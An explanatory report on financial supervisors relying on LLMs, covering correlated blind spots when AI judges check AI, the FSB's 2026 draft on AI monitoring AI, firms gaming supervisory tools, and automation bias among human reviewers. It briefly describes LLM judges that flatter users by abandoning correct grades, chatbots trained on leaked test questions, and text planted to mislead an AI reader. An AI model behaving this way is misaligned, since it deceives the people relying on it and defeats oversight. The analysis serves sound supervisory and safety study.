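Omissions are harder to check. To find out whether a summary of a bank's credit files left out an important warning, the checker has to read the files and decide which warnings matter. This repeats the original task, and a related model may miss the same warning for the same reason. Vague standards are also a problem. A model judging whether a chatbot's reply to a struggling borrower was "fair" has no short list of facts to compare, and its idea of fairness may come from much the same training text as the chatbot's.

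Two models may also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. If the lender gives both the chatbot and the supervisor's judge last year's price list, the chatbot will quote an outdated rate and the judge will accept it, even if different companies built them.

An LLM judge can also detect a mistake and then drop its objection. MSP Advisory cites 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that leading AI assistants sometimes gave answers that matched a user's beliefs instead of the truth. If a lender insists that its chatbot was right, a judge that receives this reply might change a correct grade. MSP Advisory blames training methods that reward answers people like. It makes this criticism of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so switching vendors may not remove the weakness.

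### Rules, outcomes and people

The last premise, that nothing else will catch a shared mistake, is the easiest to challenge. Ordinary software can make many checks without a language model. For example, a program can recalculate the total cost of a loan, and its result will not depend on how fluently the original figure was explained. MSP Advisory's response includes a case study in which a bank's validators match names and reconcile figures against the source documents. The bank is an invented composite, so the case is not evidence of how many errors such checks find, but they are simple to build.

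Rule-based checks are less independent than they look if an LLM supplies their inputs. For example, the software in the Bundesbank's system can apply a rule correctly to a sum that the LLM extracted wrongly. A program can also check only what someone thought to write a rule about, and nobody can write a rule for every way a chatbot might discourage a borrower from asking for help.

Supervisors can also compare complaints, defaults and refusals across lenders, using data that no single firm has. These outcomes don't depend on an LLM judge's rating of the chatbot. If one lender's customers complain about payment holidays three times as often as customers of similar lenders, examiners have a reason to look at its chatbot, even if the chatbot passed every automated test.

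This comparison works badly if all the lenders rent the same model and it gives the same bad advice everywhere, because none of them will stand out. The supervisor would have to compare them with lenders that use a different model or none, or look for a change after the vendor's last update. Outcomes also arrive late, and by the time defaults rise, the customers have already taken out the loans.

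Defenders of AI checking can reply that people share blind spots too. Goel and colleagues cite research which found that interviewers favour candidates whose knowledge and traits resemble their own. Bank validators often have the same training as the people who build the models, and may accept the same assumptions. MSP Advisory says that American guidance on model risk was partly a response to review teams that were formally independent but thought like the builders. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks, rating agencies and supervisors underestimated the danger that house prices would fall across the whole United States at once.

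It would therefore be unfair to reject an LLM judge because its errors are correlated with the chatbot's, without checking whether a human reviewer would do better. But people probably vary more than models do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters' labels, which suggests that a person would catch some errors that a second model would repeat. A single model used at twenty banks can also misread the same sentence in the same way at all of them, which is unlikely to happen with twenty separate validation teams.

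The circularity argument is therefore weak when the judge checks facts it has been given. It is strong when the judge must apply a vague standard, no rule or early outcome can settle the answer, and most firms rent the same model. Assessing the quality of a chatbot's advice to struggling borrowers comes close to meeting all three conditions.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The argument became a matter of policy in June 2026, when the Financial Stability Board published draft sound practices for AI. The Board accepted that the monitoring of AI agents may in some cases need to be "performed by AI", although firms and individuals would remain accountable. It also suggested that firms look for ways to automate parts of their performance tests.

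The draft covered how firms oversee their own AI, not the tools supervisors use. It still matters to supervisors because they rely heavily on firms' own controls. If a bank monitors its agents with a closely related model, and the supervisor examines the bank's monitoring reports with another related model, the same mistake could get past all three.

The Financial Stability Board (2026) lists more than 120 responses to the draft, from banks, trade associations, technology companies and individuals. RGP's *Response to Consultation* put the risks of using AI to oversee AI first among the risks it found missing or underdeveloped. The consultancy objected that the draft did not address blind spots the two models share, the biases of LLM judges, or the circularity of using systems with the same foundation model or training data. It did not consider the problem remote, because it expects AI to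 do most of the oversight of AI once firms use AI on a large scale.

MSP Advisory made the most detailed case. The draft warned that firms which rely on the same models may behave alike in markets, for example by all selling at once. MSP Advisory replied that this shared reliance also affects the controls meant to catch mistakes, and called the result "correlated control failure". Banks commonly organise their controls in three lines: the staff who run a system, the risk specialists who challenge them, and the auditors who review both. MSP Advisory argued that if all three use related models, they amount to a single check.

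MSP Advisory also proposed changing what counts as effective challenge. A bank's validation team could meet all the usual requirements and still use a GPT-based judge to grade a GPT-based system. MSP Advisory would also require an automated checker to be statistically independent of the system it checks. It would secure that independence mainly through different models and suppliers and a record of actual disagreement.

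The draft did touch on the point, saying that comparing one system's output with another's is most helpful when the second takes a different perspective, such as by using different data or methods. MSP Advisory quoted this passage with approval and wanted the Board to make it a requirement for all automated oversight. But the draft offered it only as an observation about benchmarking, so RGP's complaint was largely fair.

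The two consultancies disagreed about what to do. RGP supported a voluntary menu of practices and asked for the risk to be addressed explicitly. MSP Advisory thought a menu would let any firm justify adopting almost nothing, and wanted independent challenge for every use of AI where a failure would do serious harm. Its concern about weak incentives is reasonable, since the cheapest checker will often come from a vendor the bank already pays. But full statistical independence is probably unattainable when models from different vendors make so many of the same mistakes. A limit on the share of known errors that the checker misses would be easier to enforce. Neither response contained measurements from a financial firm, so the Board had no direct evidence of how large the problem is.

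According to DIGIT, the final report of October 2026 adds material on agents, vendors, documentation and transparency. Its practice on human oversight calls for supervision proportionate to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy, and its practice on vendors covers concentration in the supply chain. DIGIT's summary of the 12 practices doesn't mention any requirement that a checking model be independent of the model it checks. The practices also remain voluntary, so they don't prevent a bank from monitoring an agent with a model closely related to the agent's own.

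National rules may be more demanding. MSP Advisory points to a Canadian guideline on model risk, due to take effect in 2027, that covers AI and lists autonomous decision-making as an emerging concern. But the revised American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and a bank and its supervisor are most likely to depend on the same vendor for these kinds of AI.

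## How firms adapt to tools that assess them

Authorities usually test a tool on documents that firms wrote before the tool existed. Once firms know how a supervisor will assess them, they can adapt, and the tool's error rate can change even though nobody has altered the tool.

### Why a measure loses value

Supervisors often can't observe what they care about, so they measure something that tends to go with it. Suppose 60 of 100 lenders treat struggling borrowers well, and a tool checks whether each lender's written policy mentions free debt advice. At first, 54 good lenders and 8 bad ones pass. The check is useful because 87% of the lenders that pass treat borrowers well. Then the other 38 lenders hear about the check and add a sentence on debt advice. All 100 now pass, although 40 still treat borrowers badly, so the check no longer helps the supervisor tell good lenders from bad. Economists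 call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

That example assumes that nothing changed except the policies. Some lenders might start referring borrowers to debt advisers and then update their policies, which is an improvement. Others might make a cosmetic change, such as mentioning a debt advice link that has been on their website for years. A lender that claims to refer every struggling borrower, but refers none, is deceiving the supervisor. A tool that reads only the policies would pass all three kinds of lender, so an examiner needs other evidence, such as referral records, to tell them apart.

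Supervisors want firms to adapt in the first way. If every lender really improved, the check would also stop distinguishing between them, but borrowers would be better off.

### Filings written for machines

There is good evidence that companies adapt their wording to machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with their securities regulator. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Some investors use software that measures a report's tone by counting negative words.

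In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Older dictionaries, meant for human readers, also count words such as "liability" as negative, although they are routine in company accounts. Cao and colleagues used the list's publication as a natural experiment. They compared how the tone of company reports changed after 2011 when many machine readers were expected and when few were. Measured negative tone fell more in the reports expected to have many. The companies behind these reports avoided the listed words, which algorithms treat as negative, more than words that only the older dictionaries count as negative. If their business had simply improved, both kinds of word should have become rarer.

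The published version of the study adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account. The results again pointed to machine readership as the cause, which suggests that companies adapt to more than simple word lists. Audio software also rated executives' speech as more positive and excited at companies with many machine readers.

Choosing a milder word is usually cosmetic, but it becomes deceptive if it hides bad news. The machine readers in the study mostly worked for investors, and companies may be more careful with a supervisor that can fine them. The effect was indeed weaker where companies faced a higher risk of lawsuits. But it was stronger where they needed outside financing, so companies seem to adapt more when they have more to gain, as a firm hoping to avoid an inspection does.

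### Risk estimates that were too low

Banks can also skew the numbers they report. A bank that calculates its capital requirements with its own approved models must estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and lower estimates reduce the capital it needs. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the results in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, using data on individual loans in Germany, which introduced this approach in stages.

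In a working paper, Behn and colleagues compared default estimates with whether borrowers later defaulted, and found that the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On 10,000 loans, that would mean 50 to 100 more defaults than the bank had predicted. Another version of the paper, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that loans made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates, yet their risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank needs for a loan, were significantly lower.

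A recession could also make honest estimates too low. But the underreporting was worse at banks that gained more from it, which is hard to explain as honest error. Supervisors' approval evidently did not prevent the underreporting.

This finding applies most directly to tools that use the output of firms' own models, because these tools pass on any estimate that is too low. It applies less directly to tools that use data the firm doesn't control, such as market prices.

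In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk. A bank can't improve this ratio by adjusting a risk model, but it can replace safe loans with risky ones without making the ratio worse, so even a simple measure leaves some room for gaming.

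### Whether to keep a supervisor's model secret

A supervisor that uses its own model has to decide how much to tell firms about it. Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse this choice mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their theory, banks game a model they know, but a secret model can deter them from socially useful investments because they fear failing the test.

Suppose a bank is considering lending to a new kind of small business. It expects to lose 4% of the money, but it worries that the supervisor's secret model will project a loss of 12%, which would make the bank fail the supervisor's test. It may turn the borrowers down even if the model would have projected 4%. Publishing the model would remove that fear, but it would also reveal which risky assets the model wrongly rates as safe, and the bank could buy more of them.

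The supervisor could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams show that this can solve the underinvestment problem, but that some disclosure may still be best, for instance if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do not do much harm. A particular authority can't use the theory to predict how much gaming to expect.

### The Federal Reserve's stress test

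The Federal Reserve has recently shifted heavily towards disclosure. Its annual stress test uses 21 component models to project how large banks would cope with a severe recession over nine quarters. Most are conventional statistical models rather than LLMs, but the debate over publishing them is the best-documented one about secrecy in supervision.

The results help determine each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. If the test projects that a bank's main capital ratio would fall from 13% to 10%, its buffer is three percentage points plus an allowance for planned dividends. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to find out what lowers their projected losses.

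Until 2018, the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its stress-test models. Under new rules in 2019, it added information on certain equations and key variables, along with the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Bank trade groups sued for more openness in December 2024. In May 2025, the Federal Reserve agreed to disclose the models in full, as Risk.net reported in *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. It published the equations, variables and coefficients in October 2025.

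One argument for disclosing stress test models is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that secrecy kept outsiders from verifying the models, so little was known about their accuracy. The Federal Reserve, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), expects comments from academics, analysts and banks to improve the models. It also expects banks to plan their capital better when they know how a new business line would affect their buffer. Guynn would allow secrecy only where it prevents a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or encourages firms to share proprietary information.

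Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expects more window dressing, in which a bank makes its balance sheet look safer for the test, and temporary hedges that a bank could not realistically maintain in a crisis. Banks may neglect their own risk models in favour of the Federal Reserve's and crowd into the same assets, which could leave the whole system exposed to the risks that one model misses.

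Barr also doubts that public comments will be balanced, because banks will complain where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient. He calculates that proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have made them more lenient, raising projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal presents changes to the revenue model as largely offsetting this, but Barr doubts the offset will last. The $115 billion estimate does not measure how much banks would gain by gaming the models. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but does not try to quantify its effect on capital.

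The Federal Reserve proposed some protection against gaming. It would test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, so that it could publish the draft scenarios after the balance sheets were final. For banks with large trading operations, it would choose the date of a simulated market shock from a full year instead of a five-month window. A bank that adjusted its positions to look safer in the test would then have to maintain them for much longer. These measures would let outsiders examine the equations while making it harder for banks to prepare for a particular test. Barr objects that new restrictions on the scenarios will make them easier to anticipate.

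Supporters of disclosure have won for now. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board approved the reforms by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026. A Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), identifies Barr as the dissenter and describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposal. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger losses will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average the results of two consecutive tests for banks that take part every year. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

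It is too early to tell whether banks are gaming the published models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 stress test than in any test since 2020. This is weak evidence of gaming because Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the Board had already decided to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027, so banks had less to gain from a good result.

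Barr's preferred alternative is to separate the stress test from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. That would remove much of the incentive to game the test, but a bank with a bad result would not automatically have to hold more capital.

### Rehearsing against a language model

A bank gets one official stress test result a year, but it could query an LLM as often as it likes. Supervisors and firms rent models from many of the same companies, so a bank may be able to rent the one its supervisor uses. It could then guess the supervisor's checklist from the published rules and run drafts of its recovery plan through the model until the output lists no problems.

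Repeated attempts can make a reasonably good tool unreliable. Suppose a supervisor's tool misses a particular weakness in a plan 20% of the time, depending on the wording. If a bank tries ten versions and the results are independent, there is about an 89% chance that the tool misses the weakness in at least one, which the bank then submits.

This assumes that the bank's copy of the model behaves the same way as the supervisor's, which may be a different version or have different instructions. If a version of a plan that passed the bank's copy had a 50% chance of passing the supervisor's, the miss rate would still be about 45%. An authority that tested the tool only on old plans would continue to believe it missed 20%.

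Rehearsal can also be useful. If a bank learns from the model that its plan doesn't name anyone to run payments in a crisis, and then appoints someone, the plan has really improved. Supervisors could encourage firms to check their documents for missing items before filing. The danger is greater when a tool judges quality, since it may be easier to find convincing wording than to fix the weakness. A firm might also insert text meant to mislead an AI reader, which would be plain deception.

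Judging by the economics papers, firms will probably adapt to supervisors' LLMs if they know enough about them and have something to gain, though none of the three papers studied a supervisor's LLM. It is still conjecture that firms already rehearse this way, and the miss rates above are only illustrations. LLMs could also make some gaming harder. For example, a tool that compares a bank's plan with its past filings might detect contradictions that a word counter would miss.

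An authority can keep its choice of model and the model's instructions secret, but firms may gradually work them out. Every letter asking a bank to correct something reveals a little about what the tool flags, and a consultancy with 30 bank clients could collect many such letters. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find the tool's mistakes, as Kupiec argued about the stress test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standards and the general method but keep the exact test cases secret. When examiners check a sample of the documents the tool passed, they should include recent ones and compare them with records the firm did not write for the tool.

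The same problem arises when a supervisor examines a firm's AI directly. If test cases came from a shared collection, as Juneja and Sane propose, the first banks tested could reveal the questions to others. A lender could then train its chatbot to answer those questions without improving its other answers. To detect this, the supervisor could mix new questions of similar difficulty with the old ones. If the chatbot gets 98% of the old questions right but only 85% of the new ones, the lender has probably trained it on the old ones, and the 85% is the better guide to how it treats customers.

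## Whether human reviewers catch the tools' errors

Authorities usually answer doubts about their AI tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong. Experiments suggest that professionals catch many of an AI's mistakes but also accept some they would not have made on their own.

### What "a human in the loop" can mean

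Human oversight can involve very different amounts of work. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft lists the common forms. The Board wrote the list for firms, but supervisors can use the same forms for their own tools.

| Form | What people do | For a supervisor with thousands of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Affordable only for rare and serious decisions, such as fines |
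| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that does the monitoring | Affordable, but people see only what the AI flags |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary, for example when the AI reports low confidence | Affordable, but useless against confident mistakes unless people also make spot checks |
| Human in command | Set the AI's limits and decide how much it may do alone | Cheap, but nobody checks individual outputs |
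| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | Cheap, but someone has to notice the problem first |

The Board also lists contestability, which lets people appeal against an AI's output. Appeals take a supervisor little work because the firms do the checking, but they reveal only false alarms.

Suppose 2,000 firms each file ten documents a year, and an examiner needs two hours to read a document and check the tool's assessment. Checking every assessment this way would take 40,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 25 people. If examiners read only the tool's summary and spent ten minutes on each document, about two people could do it. The authority could truthfully say in both cases that a human approves every assessment.

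People can also approve an AI's rules instead of its decisions. The bank whose analysts approve each new fraud rule monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Nobody could review those one by one. Similarly, senior examiners could approve the checklist that an LLM applies to every bank's recovery plan. They would catch a badly chosen requirement, but not a plan that the LLM had misread.

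### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board considers human oversight meaningful only if reviewers have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. They also need to see the firm's own document instead of the tool's summary or, better, information the tool never had, such as customer complaints.

Reviewers often have too little time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court can rule for the company that bought the debt, usually because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. The attorneys worked without AI, so they weren't deferring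 to a machine, and they probably missed the defects because they had too little time.

Overruling the tool should also be as easy as agreeing with it. If an examiner can approve a rating with one click but must write a page to reject it, she will probably reject fewer ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

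The Financial Stability Board suggests rewarding good review decisions and investigating reviewers who approve everything, so that staff have a reason to check carefully. But counting approvals can mislead. If a tool gets 95 of 100 cases right, a reviewer who approves all 100 leaves five mistakes. A reviewer who overrules the tool in five cases it got right leaves ten, yet looks more careful. The authority can tell good overrides from bad ones only if it knows the right answers.

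Sometimes nobody catches the tools' errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to show that an AI has unduly swayed a reviewer when people disagree about what the unbiased answer is, for example about what counts as fair hiring. The same difficulty would arise with a tool that rates how well a bank's board governs.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Some older studies found very large effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when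 the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the corresponding shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Much of the older evidence is weaker. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much less automation bias, or none. But the radiologists were also experts, so expertise doesn't guarantee that reviewers will avoid it.

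The Los Angeles project provides the most useful recent experiment for supervisors, because checking a court file against legal requirements is much like checking a firm's filing against regulations. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. About half worked alone, and the others had an LLM assistant that judged whether each requirement was met and cited passages from the file.

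Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, they were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, a smaller gain than the roughly six points that students gained from using it.

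The assistant helped much more with some types of defect than with others. In 18 reviews, the company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these and students without it caught 11. But when the documents failed to establish who had owned the debt, each group caught only three out of six. These numbers are small. The students also had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, so busy court staff might do worse.

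A smaller experiment involved regulators' own staff. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received an AI tool's evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the real cases and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. With only 14 analysts, one or two unusually good ones could account for much of the difference. The figures also measure how much the reports helped overall, not how often analysts accepted a wrong one.

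Reviewers may be more careful about some mistakes than others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave Greek teachers student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either an AI or a human colleague had awarded it. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, more than 1,300 teachers saw a score of five out of ten and a checklist of what the student had got right. Some teachers were given work that deserved an eight, and others were given work that deserved a two.

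When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less than the other teachers did. Their final grades were on average 22% further from the right one, a modest difference. When the score was too generous, its believed source made no difference. If examiners behave the same way, they may be especially likely to correct a tool too little when it rates a bank too harshly.

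Most of the teachers said they didn't want to use AI for grading, but their distrust did not make them vigilant. In the labelling experiment, by contrast, people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Telling staff to be sceptical may help in some settings, but an authority shouldn't rely on it.

### What makes reviewers check harder

Reviewers seem to catch errors more easily when they can quickly verify the evidence a tool gives them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a page reference lets an examiner check a tool's finding that a bank's liquidity plan is adequate, whereas a paragraph explaining the finding may only persuade her.

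Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. This loses most of the time the AI would save, so an authority might do it only for a sample of cases. It may also make people less willing to change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. The rate of automation bias was about 7%, by a strict measure meant to isolate errors caused by the AI's advice.

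A warning from a manager takes far fewer resources. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' judgments varied with how sophisticated they thought their data tool was. The effect disappeared when a superior expressed concern that auditors were not sensitive enough to signs of misstatement. It is unclear how long such a warning would work before staff got used to it.

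### When staff ignore a sound tool

People can also reject good advice, leaving a tool's correct warnings unused. In a 2023 experiment, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some chose alone. Others got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

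The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet even when the AI clearly rated one applicant higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory model tended to favour men, so they picked up its bias despite ignoring much of its useful advice.

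In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and said they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They were also unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which seems more useful than just telling them to stay alert.

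Experienced staff may have personal reasons to resist the tools. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) described research in which experienced auditors discounted sound advice from specialists who had used AI. The researchers attribute this partly to discomfort with the idea that digital expertise might outrank traditional accounting expertise. Bank examiners could well feel the same, and user acceptance was one of the two main obstacles in Prenio's survey of authorities.

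False alarms are a more ordinary cause. In the earlier example, the tool flags 214 firms, but only 16 of them have a serious problem. An examiner who visits flagged firms has nearly a 40% chance of finding no serious problem in her first 12 visits. She might reasonably conclude that the tool is worthless, although visits to flagged firms find serious problems about seven times as often as random visits would. Managers should tell her beforehand how many flags are likely to be wrong.

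### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has never done a task unaided may be unable to judge how well a tool does it. The consultancy RGP, in its response to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of a loan underwriter who has always worked with an AI tool. RGP expects the problem to grow as experienced staff retire. A kill switch would also lose much of its value, because somebody has to do the work after the tool is shut off.

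The claim that AI tools weaken reviewers' judgment is mostly a prediction so far. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgment, but they only propose two experiments and report no results. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were prepared to address the risk of deskilling by limiting how staff use AI tools and giving junior auditors more training, but this doesn't establish that either measure works.

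There is some evidence on related problems. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who had fluent AI help with office work felt they understood the material well but learned the least. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had a better one. The problem there was reduced effort rather than lost skill. An examiner who has stopped paying attention can start again, but attention isn't enough for one who never learned to read a credit file.

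An authority loses little if its inspectors stop translating documents by hand, as long as someone can check a disputed passage. To protect more important skills, it could have new examiners assess some files before they see the tool's assessment. Comparing the two assessments would also reveal some problems the tool missed.

### Human review and the circularity argument

Some securities regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", The Asian Banker reports, citing IOSCO's toolkit. The judge may have the same blind spots as the AI it evaluates. Whether a human reviewer catches the errors it misses depends on which of its results the person reviews.

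In the earlier example with a million decisions, the checker with correlated errors flags 47,500, half of them wrongly, and misses 26,250 bad ones. Examiners who review every flag and never make a mistake will throw out all the false alarms, but they won't find the missed decisions because those were never flagged.

If the examiners also read 500 unflagged decisions chosen at random, they should expect to find about 14 bad ones. They would expect only one or two if the checker's errors were unrelated to those of the firm's model. Even a small sample of unflagged decisions can therefore reveal a blind spot that the checker and the model share, which reviewing flagged decisions would not uncover.

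*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a similar problem with data on American food assistance. States will soon have to pay part of these benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In the simulation, an AI flags possible mistakes in applicants' files and staff check them before any money goes out. Checking only the AI's flags brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. When staff also checked cases without flags, starting with those a statistical model rated riskiest, 26 got below it.

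The AI could not flag missing information if nothing in the file pointed to it, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Massachusetts was still above the threshold when its staff ran out of detectable errors. The flags still saved money, because reviewing cases by risk score alone brought 25 jurisdictions below the threshold but typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

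These results depend on assumptions about how well the AI and the staff perform. When Chohlas-Wood varied which errors the AI could detect, checking flags alone was enough for between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions. The simulation also gives staff a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part of a case they check, including income that nobody reported. Staff could hardly correct unreported income just by rereading the same file; they would have to phone the applicant or look up wage records.

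Like an LLM judge, an examiner who reads only a chatbot's transcript can't tell whether the lender really paused a borrower's payments. To find out, she has to check the loan system.

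## Who checks the supervisor's own models

Supervisors expect banks to keep a list of their models, test them and have independent staff challenge them. The main rules on this do not bind the authorities that wrote them.

### The symmetry principle

Under the symmetry principle, a supervisor's tools should meet at least the standard the supervisor imposes on firms. FinTech Global's *Regulators’ AI tools face the accountability test* presents the case for this principle by retelling a post by Sherlocq, a company whose software tracks regulation for firms. Sherlocq's customers would probably welcome limits on supervisors, but its argument still deserves an answer.

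A supervisor's model can make the same kinds of mistakes as a firm's. If an authority trains a tool mostly on past enforcement cases, the tool will direct examiners to the kinds of firm they have already investigated. For example, if an authority has spent ten years pursuing small brokers for selling unsuitable products, its tool may rank them as the riskiest firms and overlook a large payment company that is losing track of its customers' money.

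A faulty model can do wider damage at a supervisor than at a bank, where a faulty lending model harms that bank's customers. If the tool a supervisor uses to rank firms for inspection is faulty, it can misdirect inspections across a whole sector. Firms also can't easily change supervisors the way unhappy customers can often change banks.

FinTech Global adds that a supervisor using a tool it can't explain would be asking firms for transparency it can't provide itself. This is the weakest part of the case for holding supervisors to the same standards as firms, because a hypocritical supervisor may still be right that a lender discriminates. The better reason is that testing prevents wrong decisions. An authority that has to validate its own LLM will also learn which of its demands on firms are workable.

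Supervisors may need fewer safeguards against deliberate distortion than banks do, because they do not compete and earn nothing from a model that understates risk. Banks can profit from such a model, as the German loan data suggested. But an authority that has spent three years building a tool also has reasons to think well of it, and an honest mistake can mislead examiners as badly as a self-serving one.

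The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the British rules also known as SS1/23, count a model as in use when its output is "a basis for informing business decisions", so a bank is not excused because its model only advises. Supervisors can also argue that their own tools only advise, but advice can matter a great deal in supervision too, since examiners may never look at a firm that a tool ranks near the bottom of its list.

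Confidentiality is a stronger objection, but only to publishing the details. An authority's files contain firms' secrets, and a full description of a tool could help firms game it. However, banks do not have to publish their model reviews either. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to provide their self-assessments only on request. An authority could likewise give its own reviews to an outside reviewer on request, under a duty of secrecy. But often nobody has the power to request an authority's reviews at any time, as a supervisor can with a bank's.

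A small authority may also be unable to afford a validation team. The rules for firms already deal with this problem by requiring less from simpler firms and for less important models. An LLM judge whose grades could lead to a fine needs much more checking than a tool that translates letters, which needs only light checks. Small authorities could also share reviewers.

### What the model-risk rules require of firms

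The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to British banks, building societies and some large investment firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not apply to insurers, credit unions or British branches of foreign banks. Its five principles cover identifying and risk-ranking models, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and safeguards for models that perform badly.

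A senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework, and the bank must assess itself against the principles at least once a year. Validators should not take part in developing the model or have a stake in its approval. The definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so an LLM that rates complaints as "serious" or "minor" could well count as one.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by the federal financial supervisor OSFI, is broader. It covers all federally regulated institutions, including insurers, and expressly includes AI. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions must rate each model's risk, considering factors such as its autonomy and its effect on customers. Similar factors determine how far they must be able to explain the model. Reviewers independent of the developers must reassess a model when its algorithm or data changes significantly.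 An institution may still approve a model with known weaknesses if it adds safeguards or justifies the decision.

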